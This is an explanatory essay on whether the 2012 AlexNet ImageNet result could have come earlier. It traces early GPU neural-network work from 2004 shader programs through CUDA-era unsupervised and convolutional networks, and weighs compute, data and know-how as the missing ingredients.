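# Could the 2012 AlexNet breakthrough have happened years earlier?

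## What AlexNet was and what the question asks

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton developed it at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly contest in which programs name the object in a photograph. AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), a paper by the contest's organisers, describes 2012 as a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries a year later used deep networks of the same type.

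Most of AlexNet's main ideas were more than twenty years old by 2012. Researchers had its training method and its general type of network by the end of the 1980s, and some had been running neural networks on graphics cards since about 2004. Whether the breakthrough could have happened in 2004 or 2008 depends on what was still missing in those years and on what one means by "happened".

### How a neural network learns

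A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixel values and the last gives a probability for every category. The weights start random. Training runs labeled images through the network, measures the error, and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

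Finding those directions by trial would be hopeless with millions of weights. Back-propagation finds them with the chain rule of calculus, which builds up the effect of an early weight on the final error from products of factors, one for each layer in between. The method works back from the error towards the input and reuses the products it already has at each layer, so one backward pass covers all the weights and takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall the excitement of the 1980s, when several groups found that they could train multi-layer networks this way. They also recall the disappointment that followed when networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, proved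 very hard to train.

Vanishing gradients are part of the reason. Networks of that period often used the sigmoid activation function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any input into the range from 0 to 1 and whose slope never exceeds 1/4. The gradient is a product of terms from successive layers, and each sigmoid layer contributes a factor of at most 1/4. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, puts the resulting shrinkage at 4 to the power of the number of layers. Ignoring the weights, which also enter the product, that is about a thousandfold over five layers and a millionfold over ten, so the layers nearest the image receive almost no signal and hardly learn. AlexNet instead used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and whose slope is 1 wherever the neuron is active.

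In the years before AlexNet, many of the researchers who still worked on deep networks focused on unsupervised pre-training. They first trained the layers on unlabelled data, often one at a time, so that each learned to capture regularities in its input. They then trained the network on labelled data with back-propagation, starting from useful weights instead of random ones. The approach also appealed to them because unlabelled images were plentiful and labelled ones scarce. AlexNet did not use pre-training, although Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they expected it would help.

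The other constant danger is overfitting. A network with more weights than its training data can determine may memorise the training images and then fail on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues point out that a label chosen from 1,000 categories supplies about 10 bits of information. Their 1.2 million images therefore supplied about 12 million bits, but their network had 60 million weights, so overfitting remained a serious problem even though the labelled collection was huge for its time. One of their remedies was dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step.

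### Convolution, and why it suits a graphics chip

AlexNet is a convolutional neural network (CNN). CNNs limit the number of weights by assuming that nearby pixels are the most closely related and that the same pattern can be worth detecting anywhere in an image. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results.

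Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* has an example small enough to do by hand. The image is three pixels by three, with rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8. The filter is two by two, with rows 0 1 and 2 3. In the top left position the filter covers the pixels 0, 1, 3 and 4, which gives

0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19.

One step to the right the answer is 25, and the two lower positions give 37 and 43. The output is a new, slightly smaller image with rows 19 25 and 37 43. The meaning of this image depends on the filter. A filter with just two weights, 1 and −1 side by side, gives zero where neighbouring pixels are equal and a nonzero value where they differ, so it detects vertical edges. The weights don't have to be chosen by hand. The textbook's code starts from two random weights, compares the output with the desired one, and after ten corrections arrives at roughly 1.04 and −0.93.

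Using filters greatly reduces the number of weights a layer needs. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels across three colour channels, for a total of about 35,000 weights. It uses these to compute 290,400 output values per image. If each output had a separate weight for each of the 150,528 input values, the layer would need nearly 44 billion weights.

Convolution reduces the number of weights much more than the amount of arithmetic, because the layer applies each filter at every position. But the output values of a layer don't depend on one another, so a chip with many processors can compute many of them at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is such a chip. Manufacturers had spent years making GPUs fast at drawing computer games, which also requires doing the same simple calculation for many points. An ordinary processor (CPU) of the period had a handful of cores,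 each with elaborate circuitry for running any kind of program quickly, while a GPU had hundreds of simple cores.

An earlier edition of the chapter *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains the GPU's advantage through electrical power. Power consumption rises roughly with the square of clock speed, so 16 cores running at a quarter of the speed draw about as much power as one fast core and do four times the arithmetic. The processors also need memory that can supply them with numbers constantly. Dive into Deep Learning lists about 1.6 trillion floating-point operations per second and 192 gigabytes per second of memory traffic for the GTX 580, the Nvidia gaming card that Krizhevsky used, compared with about 0.2 trillion and 20 gigabytes for a four-core CPU of the same period.

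None of this speed came automatically. Krizhevsky wrote his own convolution code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs in a C-like language.

### The network and its training run

AlexNet has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. The last three are fully connected, meaning every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. The first two of these have 4,096 neurons each, and the final one has an output for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has about 60 million weights and 650,000 neurons in total.

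AlexNet follows the general plan of LeNet, the network for reading handwritten digits that grew out of Yann LeCun's work of 1989, but on a far larger scale. Dive into Deep Learning compares its own version of LeNet with a version of AlexNet cut down to ten categories, and finds that the latter has 760 times as many weights and needs 2,250 times as much arithmetic per image. The convolutional layers in that cut-down AlexNet hold only 8% of the weights but account for 95% of the multiplications, which is why fast convolution code mattered so much. Despite their small share of the weights, these layers also matter for accuracy. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle convolutional layers from the original AlexNet, its first guess became wrong for about 2% more of the images.

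The training images came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs presented in 2009. The contest used a subset of about 1.2 million training images, roughly 1,000 in each of 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues scaled every image to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224-by-224 cutouts and their mirror images, which multiplied the number of distinct, though very similar, examples by 2,048. They also varied the colours slightly. The CPU prepared these variants while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so preparing them added no training time.

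AlexNet was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on a GTX 580 graphics card, so its designers put half of the filters on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. The two-card network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers.

Training went through the images about 90 times in batches of 128, with all the weights corrected after each batch, or about 840,000 times in total. Krizhevsky and colleagues set the size of the corrections by hand and divided it by ten whenever the error on a separate set of images stopped falling, which they did three times. The run took five to six days. The equipment around the two cards was also modest. The system needed 27 gigabytes of disk space for the images and around 5 gigabytes of ordinary memory, according to the team's workshop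 slides, which ImageNet hosts.

### The 2012 result

The contest scored entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. It allowed five guesses because a photograph may contain several things but has only one label. A single AlexNet's first guess was wrong on 40.7% of the images.

The winning 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Two of them had an extra convolutional layer and had first trained on a much larger release of ImageNet, with 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories.

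| System | Labelled images used | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven networks (winning entry) | Contest images, plus the larger release for two networks | 15.3% |
| Average of five networks | Contest images only | 16.4% |
| One network | Contest images only | 18.2% |
| Runner-up (ISI, University of Tokyo) | Contest images | 26.2% |

The single-network figure comes from the validation images, for which contestants had the labels. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 points, so the figure can be compared with the runner-up's test error. One network, trained for less than a week on two gaming cards, would have beaten the runner-up by eight points, even without the averaging and additional data that widened the margin.

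Training one network took five to six days, so that figure understates the computing time behind the whole entry. Training the entry's five standard networks one after another would have taken 25 to 30 days on two GPUs. The two larger networks and all the trial runs that led to the final design took additional time.

AlexNet displaced systems like that of the runner-up, a group from Tokyo. According to its own account in ImageNet (2012), the group computed several hand-designed descriptions of each image, capturing such things as local edges, texture and colour, then trained a simple classifier on each description and added up the scores. Only these last steps involved learning. Oxford, Amsterdam and a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA used similar methods, and their best entries had error rates between 27.0% and 29.6%. These four experienced groups finished within three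 and a half points of one another, and more than ten points behind the one team whose system learned everything from the pixels. A later analysis by ImageNet (2013) found that AlexNet did better than the Tokyo system on nearly all categories.

### What "earlier" could mean

"Could it have happened earlier?" runs together three questions, and two people can give opposite answers without disagreeing about any fact.

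Suppose someone in an earlier year had the finished code and the labelled images. Could any machine of that year have completed the training? The answer depends mostly on the number of operations (about 6.5 × 10^17 for one network, by the textbook's estimate) and the machine's speed and memory. But a national laboratory could afford machines that a graduate student could not, and few people would start a six-month run, even if it was possible in principle. The answer also depends on whether the target is the single network at 18.2% or the whole contest entry.

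Without the finished code, the question becomes whether anyone at the time could have known what to calculate. AlexNet depended on many choices that no theory dictated, including the number and size of the filters, the activation function, the scale of the random starting weights and the schedule for correcting them. Some mattered more than one would guess. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that constantly pulling all weights slightly towards zero, normally a guard against overfitting, was important for the network to learn at all. Researchers also needed a reason to begin, and by the same account many had wrongly concluded that training a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult. Computer speed mattered here because people find good settings largely by trying them. A researcher can run dozens of trials in a year if each takes six days, but only two if each takes six months.

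Even if an earlier network had worked well, it might not have convinced the field. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, around the time of their own success, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Good results on a small or unfamiliar test were unlikely to persuade reviewers with that view. AlexNet's 2012 results came from a public contest that had existed only since 2010. The contest kept its answers hidden, and leading groups had entered their own best methods. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a year or two.

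The three main candidates for what was missing before 2012 are compute (parallel computing that a research group could afford), data (enough labelled images) and know-how (knowledge, published or held by a few people, of which designs, settings and code make training work). Textbook authors have not settled on a list. The current chapter in Dive into Deep Learning names all three as catalysts that came together in 2012. The earlier edition attributes the breakthrough to two key factors, data and hardware, and mentions the missing training techniques only as a further obstacle.

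All three ingredients may have been necessary even if not all of them determined the date. The binding constraint is the ingredient that would have brought the result forward if it alone had arrived earlier. There may not be exactly one. If cheap parallel computing and a large labelled collection both became available only shortly before 2012, having just one of them five years sooner would have gained little, because the date would have depended on both.

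## Neural networks on graphics cards, 2004–2006

Researchers were running neural networks on gaming cards more than eight years before AlexNet. In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) reported a network that found text in images about 20 times faster on a graphics card than on a CPU. Microsoft had filed a provisional patent application on the same idea in December 2003, a month before Oh and Jung submitted their paper. In *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) described Microsoft's method in detail, including how to train a network on the card as well as run it.

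Researchers therefore had the idea of using graphics cards for neural networks before 2012. It is harder to say whether the cards were good enough. The best evidence is the speedups these groups measured, but a speedup depends as much on the quality of the CPU program as on the graphics card.

### Calculating by drawing triangles

A graphics card in 2004 drew the triangles that make up objects in 3D games, and it had no command for multiplying two matrices. For each pixel inside a triangle, the chip ran a small program called a pixel shader to calculate the pixel's colour, which it stored as four numbers. By 2003, programmers could write their own shaders and use them to calculate things other than colours.

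To run a network this way, the programmer stores the weights and inputs as textures, the images that games apply to surfaces to make them look like brick, for example. The programmer then marks out a rectangle of graphics memory, called a viewport, and tells the card to draw a triangle large enough to contain it. The card calculates only the pixels inside the viewport, so the result is a rectangular block of numbers, or matrix. For each pixel, the shader looks up values in the textures, does arithmetic on them and writes the answer as the pixel's "colour". The output becomes a texture for the next drawing step and is never shown on the screen.

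This works well when each output depends on only a few inputs. Subtracting one list of numbers from another takes a single drawing pass, and so does applying the activation function to a whole layer. A neuron's weighted sum is harder because it combines hundreds of products into one number. A shader could write only to its own pixel and could not read its neighbours' results during the same pass. Shaders also had no general way to loop, and one popular card limited them to 96 instructions. These restrictions helped make the chip fast by keeping each pixel independent of the others.

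Steinkraus and colleagues worked around the restrictions by splitting the sum across several passes. In their patent application, each pass multiplies the next 12 inputs by the matching weights, adds up the products and stores the partial sum, for all the neurons in a layer at once. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, so the first layer needs 66 passes. Adding up the partial sums, at most eight at a time, takes about ten more. By 2012, a programmer could write the same calculation as an ordinary loop in CUDA.

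### A text detector in Seoul

Oh and Jung, at Soongsil University, wanted to find text in pictures and video. Their network took an 11-by-11-pixel window as input and classified the middle pixel as text or not text. The network was tiny, with 30 neurons in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output), but it had to run once for every position in the image.

They saw that these repetitions suited the card. If each row of a matrix W holds one neuron's weights, and each column of a matrix X holds one window's pixels, the product WX contains every neuron's weighted sum for every window. Adding a constant for each neuron and applying the sigmoid completes the layer. One large matrix product replaces thousands of small calculations, and the card can use each weight many times.

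On an ATI Radeon 9700 PRO, the matrix multiplication took 0.030 (presumably seconds; the paper's table gives no unit), the sigmoid took 0.031, and creating the textures took 0.469. Preparing the data therefore took almost nine tenths of the card's total time of 0.53. The CPU took 11.74, about 22 times as long as the card.

The ratio is impressive but weak evidence about training. Oh and Jung don't describe their CPU program, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the card and how much from slow CPU code. They also used a network that was already trained. Training adds a backward pass and an update to every weight, and those steps turned out to demand more of the card.

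Others had similar ideas around this time. Gauntt (2010) describes a 2004 implementation by Rolfes, who combined standard graphics commands with hand-tuned assembly code for the card. The patents also cite a 1998 paper by Bohn on using graphics hardware for Kohonen feature maps, a type of neural network that arranges data on a grid without needing labels.

### Training on the card

Microsoft's interest in graphics cards came from handwriting recognition, where training a system for one language took from one week to more than three. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard begin by warning that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster". One of them had worked on several such projects, including analog chips and parallel computers. The machines were expensive, badly documented and obsolete within a few years. A high-end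 graphics card, by contrast, cost $200 to $500, and a program written for it would run faster on the next generation of cards.

They considered several learning methods and rejected most of them, including support vector machines and decision trees, because these methods read too much memory for the amount of arithmetic they do. Neural networks were a better fit as long as the weights stayed on the card. The connection could carry about a gigabyte per second from the CPU to the card, but far less in the other direction. The CPU therefore sent images in groups of 1,000 and read back the weights only occasionally. The CPU also enlarged the training set by making shifted and rotated copies of the images. AlexNet's designers also assigned this kind of work to the CPU.

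The test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The network had two fully connected layers of weights and no convolution. About twenty different shaders carried out the forward pass, back-propagation and the weight corrections. For comparison, Steinkraus and colleagues also trained the network on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, first with their own CPU program and then with Intel's Math Kernel Library, a collection of optimised routines for matrix arithmetic. The table gives training speeds relative to their own CPU program.

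| Hidden neurons | Own CPU program, images per second | Intel library on the CPU | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra | ATI Radeon X800 (too inaccurate to use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1× | 1.3× | 2.1× |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2× | 2.3× | 5.9× |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2× | 3.3× | 7.0× |

The main result was a 3.3-fold speedup on the GeForce, but the Intel library made training 2.2 times faster without a graphics card. Much of the library's gain came from back-propagation, which uses the weight matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The simple program jumped around in memory to do this, while the library moved the matrix in small blocks. Compared with the library, the GeForce was 1.5 times as fast on the largest network, about as fast on the middle one and clearly slower on the smallest. One pass through the 60,000 digits with 1,000 hidden neurons would have taken about 11 minutes with the simple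 program, 5 with the library and 3.5 on the card.

That is a small gain for such laborious programming, though the chip may have been capable of more. Steinkraus and colleagues write that their speeds were well below what the manufacturers advertised, and that neither Nvidia nor ATI had published the details of its memory system needed to optimise the code. Their training method probably slowed the card too. They corrected the weights after each image, which they thought worked better for handwriting, so the card had to go through all of the network's roughly 800,000 weights for one image, do a few operations with each and start again. Oh and Jung had applied the same weights to many windows at once, and AlexNet would process its images in batches. The shortfall may therefore have come partly from a lack of know-how and documentation, and only partly from the limits of the chip.

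The trend across the three networks is more encouraging than the best figure, because the GeForce's advantage grew with every increase in size while the library's stayed almost constant. Steinkraus and colleagues also expected the GeForce's advantage to grow with time, since GPUs were improving faster than CPUs and the latest generation had already doubled their speed. They did not try a network with more than 1,000 hidden neurons.

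### The precision problem

The fastest card in the test, ATI's Radeon X800, ran the largest network seven times as fast as the simple CPU program, but a network trained on it made about twice as many errors as one trained on the CPU.

The card calculated with 24-bit numbers, of which 16 bits held the digits (the mantissa) and the rest held the sign and scale. Near 1, the closest numbers this format can represent are about 0.000015 apart. If a weight of 1 should grow by 0.000005 after each of a thousand images, it should end up at 1.005, but each addition is too small to register and the weight stays at 1. Learning depends on accumulating such small changes. The 32-bit numbers on the GeForce have steps 128 times finer, and the GeForce trained networks as accurately as the CPU did.

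Running a finished network involves no such accumulation, and there the Radeon's outputs were identical to the CPU's. The Radeon was also the fastest option tested for running the medium and large networks, at up to 3.4 times the speed of the simple program. A card could therefore do very well in a test like Oh and Jung's and still fail at training.

As a remedy, the patent application proposes storing each weight in two places, one for the leading digits and one for the trailing digits. The 2005 paper gives no results for this method and instead points to the next generation of ATI cards, which were rumoured to use 32 bits. Low precision was an obstacle on the ATI cards of the time, but it can't explain a delay until 2012, because the GeForce was already precise enough.

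The application also reports a much larger speedup than the paper, nearly tenfold on an older ATI card, the Radeon 9800, against a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4. It names the same digit task but gives neither the network's size nor its accuracy after training. The paper's figures are the better guide because they include a stronger CPU comparison and a check on errors. *Processing machine learning techniques using a graphics processing unit* (Buck, Simard and Steinkraus, 2009), the second patent in the series, lists a full US application from April 2004 and a first grant in 2007. It covers placing a rectangular viewport inside a triangle. By the time the 2005 paper appeared, Ian Buck had moved to Nvidia, which released CUDA two years later.

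### Turning convolution into a matrix product

The 2005 paper ends with a note that a convolutional version was under way. Siddhartha Puri had one by August of that year, when he filed the patent application for Microsoft's *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units*. It covers all of training, forward and backward, for a network that reads handwritten characters. Much of the text describes ways to save time on the card. Every drawing pass took a fixed amount of time on top of its arithmetic, so Puri combined the formulas algebraically to need fewer passes. If-then instructions were also slow, so where they only checked whether a filter had run over the edge of an image, he replaced them with a graphics setting that returns zero for anything outside a texture.

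Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, then compared this approach with a better way of doing convolution on an ordinary CPU. The direct method loops over a few rows of a few weights at each position of a filter. These loops are so short that the CPU spends much of its time starting and ending them, and the pixels it needs aren't next to one another in memory. Chellapilla and colleagues used a method they called unrolling, which rearranged the data so that an entire layer became one large matrix multiplication.

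A two-by-two filter fits in four positions on the three-by-three image from the previous section, which has rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8. Unrolling copies the four pixels under each position into a row of a new matrix and writes each filter as a column of a second matrix. The first filter below is the one used earlier, with rows 0 1 and 2 3, and the second has rows 1 0 and 0 1.

| Filter position | Row of copied pixels | Times column (0, 1, 2, 3) | Times column (1, 0, 0, 1) |
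|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 19 | 4 |
| Top right | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 25 | 6 |
| Bottom left | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 37 | 10 |
| Bottom right | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 43 | 12 |

The first filter gives 19, 25, 37 and 43, the same values as sliding it by hand. Multiplying the four-by-four matrix of pixels by the four-by-two matrix of filters gives all eight outputs in one operation. The pixel matrix holds 16 numbers instead of the original nine because some pixels are repeated, with the central one appearing four times. But the program copies the pixels only once, however many filters there are, so with 50 filters the extra work of copying is negligible.

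Real layers usually have several input images, such as the outputs of the previous layer's filters. *Unfolded convolution for fast feature extraction* (Simard, Steinkraus and Chellapilla, 2009), a patent that Microsoft applied for in October 2005, gives an example with three. The pixels from all three images go side by side in the same row, which then has 12 entries, so the innermost loop runs 12 steps, compared with only two in the direct method.

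Training uses the same method. The layer's outputs are the pixel matrix times the filter matrix. Multiplying the transposed pixel matrix (with rows and columns exchanged) by the output errors gives the corrections to the filters. Multiplying the output errors by the transposed filter matrix gives the errors to pass back to the previous layer. Since some pixels appear several times in the pixel matrix, the program then adds up the errors for all copies of each pixel. A convolutional layer thus needs three matrix products per training step. Programmers had spent years making matrix products fast, and the standard routines for them, BLAS (basic linear algebra subroutines), were available for ordinary processors.

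### How little the card added

Chellapilla and colleagues tested both approaches on character recognition. OpenGenus' *High performance CNN for document processing*, a summary of their paper, lists the tasks as the MNIST digits and a set of 94 printable characters, with error rates below 1.2%. Unrolling and BLAS together made the CPU program 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, while the graphics card made it 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. According to OpenGenus, unrolling without BLAS gave no speedup, so the CPU gain depended on having those optimised routines.

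Comparing the lower ends of the two ranges, and then the upper ends, suggests that the card was only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the well-written CPU program. The published ranges don't show which results belong to the same network, but even the pairing most favourable to the card, 4.1 against 2.4, gives a factor of 1.7. These estimates are close to the 1.5 that Steinkraus and colleagues' figures imply for a different kind of network. In both cases, a team could get most of the benefit by improving its CPU code, without learning to write the computation as operations for drawing triangles. By contrast, Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported a hundredfold acceleration of training with CUDA.

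Unrolling stayed in use longer than the shader programs did. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014) describes unrolling as a popular way to compute convolutions and credits Chellapilla and colleagues. The technique rearranges data and doesn't require a graphics card, so someone could have used it on a CPU years earlier.

By the end of 2005, Microsoft had convolution and back-propagation running together on a consumer GPU, which is evidence against the view that AlexNet was late because nobody had thought of using graphics cards. But a 1.5-fold speedup over good CPU code would not have cut a year of training to a week, and it gave other laboratories little reason to adopt GPUs.

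None of these groups tested a large network. The convolutional network that OpenGenus describes had 133,780 weights, while AlexNet had about 450 times as many, and Puri's version took 29-by-29-pixel images of characters as input. The GeForce's advantage grew with network size, which suggests that it would have been greater still on a large network. But memory might have been a limit, because the Radeon 9800 in Microsoft's patent application had 256 megabytes, and AlexNet's weights alone take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each.

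## CUDA and large unsupervised networks, 2007–2010

From 2007, programmers no longer had to turn a neural network into a series of drawing operations to run it on a GPU. NVIDIA (2006) had unveiled CUDA in November 2006, with a compiler for GPU programs written in an extended form of C. NVIDIA (2007) released a public beta in February 2007, and version 1.0 followed in June. The first cards that could run CUDA, the GeForce 8800 series, cost $449 and $599, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006). In slides from April 2008, NVIDIA (2008) reported that more than 46 million CUDA-capable GPUs had been sold and put the cost of getting started at about $200.

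Cheap parallel hardware that people could program in C was on sale about five years before AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition. By 2009, several university groups were using it for neural networks, and one had trained a network with more weights than AlexNet.

### What CUDA changed for a programmer

In its guide to CUDA 1.0, NVIDIA (2007) listed what had made GPUs hard to use for anything but graphics. Programmers had to work through an interface designed for drawing, and their programs could read from any location in the card's memory but could not write to an arbitrary location. CUDA removed both restrictions.

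*Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) explains the new approach with a small calculation that replaces every number y in a list with ax + y. An ordinary C program loops through the list. In CUDA, the programmer instead writes the instructions for a single element and asks for one thread, meaning one run of those instructions, per element. Threads are grouped into blocks, in this example of 256, so the program starts four blocks for a list of 1,000 numbers. Each thread works out which element to handle from its block number and its own number within the block, both counted from zero. Thread 10 of block 2, for example, handles element 2 × 256 + 10 = 522. The last 24 threads have no element and do nothing.

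The card assigns the blocks to its multiprocessors, each of which has eight simple cores. Because no block may depend on another block's results, the card can run them in any order, and the same program works on a cheap card with few multiprocessors or an expensive one with thirty. Threads within a block share 16 kilobytes of fast memory, and the programmer can make them all wait at a given line until the last one arrives. Fetching a number from the card's main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, but a block can fetch a piece of an image once and keep it in shared memory for many threads to use.

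CUDA made neural networks much easier to program on a GPU. Microsoft's shader program had needed dozens of drawing passes for a single layer. With CUDA, a programmer could write a loop or call the matrix multiplication routine in CUBLAS, Nvidia's version of the BLAS routines, which was supplied with CUDA.

Writing fast CUDA programs still took skill. A graphics card reads memory several times faster when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, so the programmer has to arrange the data that way. Uetz and Behnke (2009) found in *Large-scale Object Recognition with CUDA-accelerated Hierarchical Neural Networks* that CUDA code needed far more manual optimisation than a conventional CPU program.

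The connection between the card and the rest of the computer also remained slow. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, report that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which computation took only 0.5%. That share is too small to be right, because completing the required 2 billion operations in 0.1 milliseconds would take almost 20 times the peak speed of such a card. But even at peak speed, computation would have taken only about a tenth of the 20 milliseconds, so their advice to limit transfers is sound. They kept all the weights on the card throughout training, sent the training examples in large batches and copied the weights back only at the end.

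### How a deep belief network learns

Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford University wanted to speed up unsupervised learning. One of their two test cases was the deep belief network, which learns from unlabelled data one layer at a time by a method Hinton and colleagues had proposed in 2006.

Each step trains a restricted Boltzmann machine, which consists of a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. For the first machine, the visible units are the pixels. In the simplest version each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and the state of one layer sets the probabilities for the other:

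P(h_j = 1 given x) = sigmoid(b_j + Σ_i w_ij x_i)

P(x_i = 1 given h) = sigmoid(c_i + Σ_j w_ij h_j)

Here x_i is a visible unit, h_j is a hidden unit, w_ij is the weight between them, and b_j and c_i are adjustable constants. The machine uses the same weights in both directions, so it can turn an image into a pattern of hidden units and turn such a pattern back into an image.

Training should make the machine likely to produce images like the real ones. Computing the exact corrections takes too long, so Raina and colleagues used an approximation called contrastive divergence. It starts from a real image and draws a random on or off state for each hidden unit, using the first formula. From those states it draws a reconstructed image with the second formula, and from the reconstruction it draws the hidden units again. Then it corrects every weight:

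w_ij ← w_ij + η (⟨x_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨x_i h_j⟩_sample)

The angle brackets stand for averages over a batch of images, first for the real ones and then for the reconstructions, and η sets the size of the corrections. Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are both on for 30% of the real images but only 20% of the reconstructions. With η = 0.1, the weight between them grows by 0.01, which makes them more likely to be on together. When the two averages agree, the weight stops changing.

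Once the first machine is trained, its hidden units' responses to the images become the input for a second machine, and so on up the network. None of this training requires labels. A researcher can then train a classifier on the top layers' responses to a small set of labelled images.

The method suits a GPU because each of these steps, apart from the sigmoids and the random draws, is a matrix multiplication when done for a whole batch of images.

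### A hundred million weights on one gaming card

Raina and colleagues used a single GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores and 1 gigabyte of memory. They compared it with a 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU running Goto BLAS, the faster of two optimised matrix libraries they tried. The table shows how long each took to train restricted Boltzmann machines of four sizes on a million examples, in batches of 192.

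| Visible × hidden units | Weights | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9× |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2× |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0× |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6× |

Raina and colleagues attribute the higher speedups on large machines to the GPU, which can keep its cores busier when the matrices are big. Their times suggest that the CPU's slowdown per weight contributed more. Between the second row and the last, the number of weights grows about 11-fold and the GPU's time 9-fold, but the CPU's time grows 42-fold. If the CPU had maintained its speed per weight, the largest speedup would have been about 19, still more than ten times the advantage that Microsoft's shader programs had over good CPU code.

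The largest network in the paper had 96 million weights in four layers, compared with 1.6 to 3.8 million weights in published deep belief networks. To make this size manageable, Raina and colleagues connected each hidden unit in the first layer to one patch of the image rather than to every pixel, and they connected the higher layers in the same way. They write that the GPU cut the training time for a network of about this size from several weeks to around a day. They give no detailed timings for it, and on two similar single-layer models the GPU was only 9 to 10 times as fast as the dual-core CPU, because many small matrices use less of its capacity than a few large ones. At that rate, a day of training on the GPU would take about ten days on the CPU, so "several weeks" seems too high.

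AlexNet had 60 million weights three years later, on two cards with three times as much memory each. A network with that many weights was therefore possible before 2012. But the Stanford network needed less computation per weight. Each patch had its own weights, used once per pass, while AlexNet applied each filter all over the image. Contrastive divergence takes roughly ten operations per weight, or about 1 billion per image for the Stanford network. Training AlexNet took about 6 billion per image.

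The bigger difference is that Raina and colleagues reported only running times. They trained on patches cut from unlabelled photographs of natural scenes and didn't test whether the network could recognise anything, so their results are strong evidence about computing speed but none about accuracy.

They also came close to AlexNet's kind of network. They point out that the model becomes convolutional if all the patches share one set of weights and lie one pixel apart. Their GPU code for that case convolved 32 images of 128 by 128 pixels with 32 filters more than 100 times as fast as a C program.

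### Learning from labels in Bonn and Innsbruck

Sven Behnke's group at the University of Bonn was training networks on labelled images with back-propagation. Rafael Uetz had built an object-recognition network in CUDA for his diploma thesis, *Parallele Implementierung hierarchischer neuronaler Netze mit lokaler Konnektivität* (2009). Because existing image collections were artificial or too uniform, he and Behnke made their own from LabelMe, a public archive of street and indoor photographs annotated by volunteers. Their dataset had 40,000 training images of 256 by 256 pixels, the image size AlexNet's designers later chose. Half the images showed one of 12 kinds of object, such as a car, a tree or a keyboard, and the other half showed random scenery.

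Each neuron in their network took input from a small area of the layer below but had its own weights, so the network was not strictly convolutional. The network's input included the output of four fixed edge filters along with the colours, so it didn't learn everything from the pixels. On a GTX 285, one pass through the training images took 70 seconds, and all 1,000 passes would have taken about 20 hours. The network misclassified 16.3% of the test images.

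Scherer and Behnke built a true convolutional network on the same model of card. One of their largest test networks took 512 by 512 pixel images and needed 34 milliseconds of training time per image, compared with 3.75 seconds on the CPU. They achieved this by having each block of threads handle one training image and by using every pixel 128 times once it was in shared memory, so that speed was limited by arithmetic rather than memory. Their error rate was 8.6% on NORB, a collection of photographs of 50 toys in five categories, taken from many angles and in different lighting.

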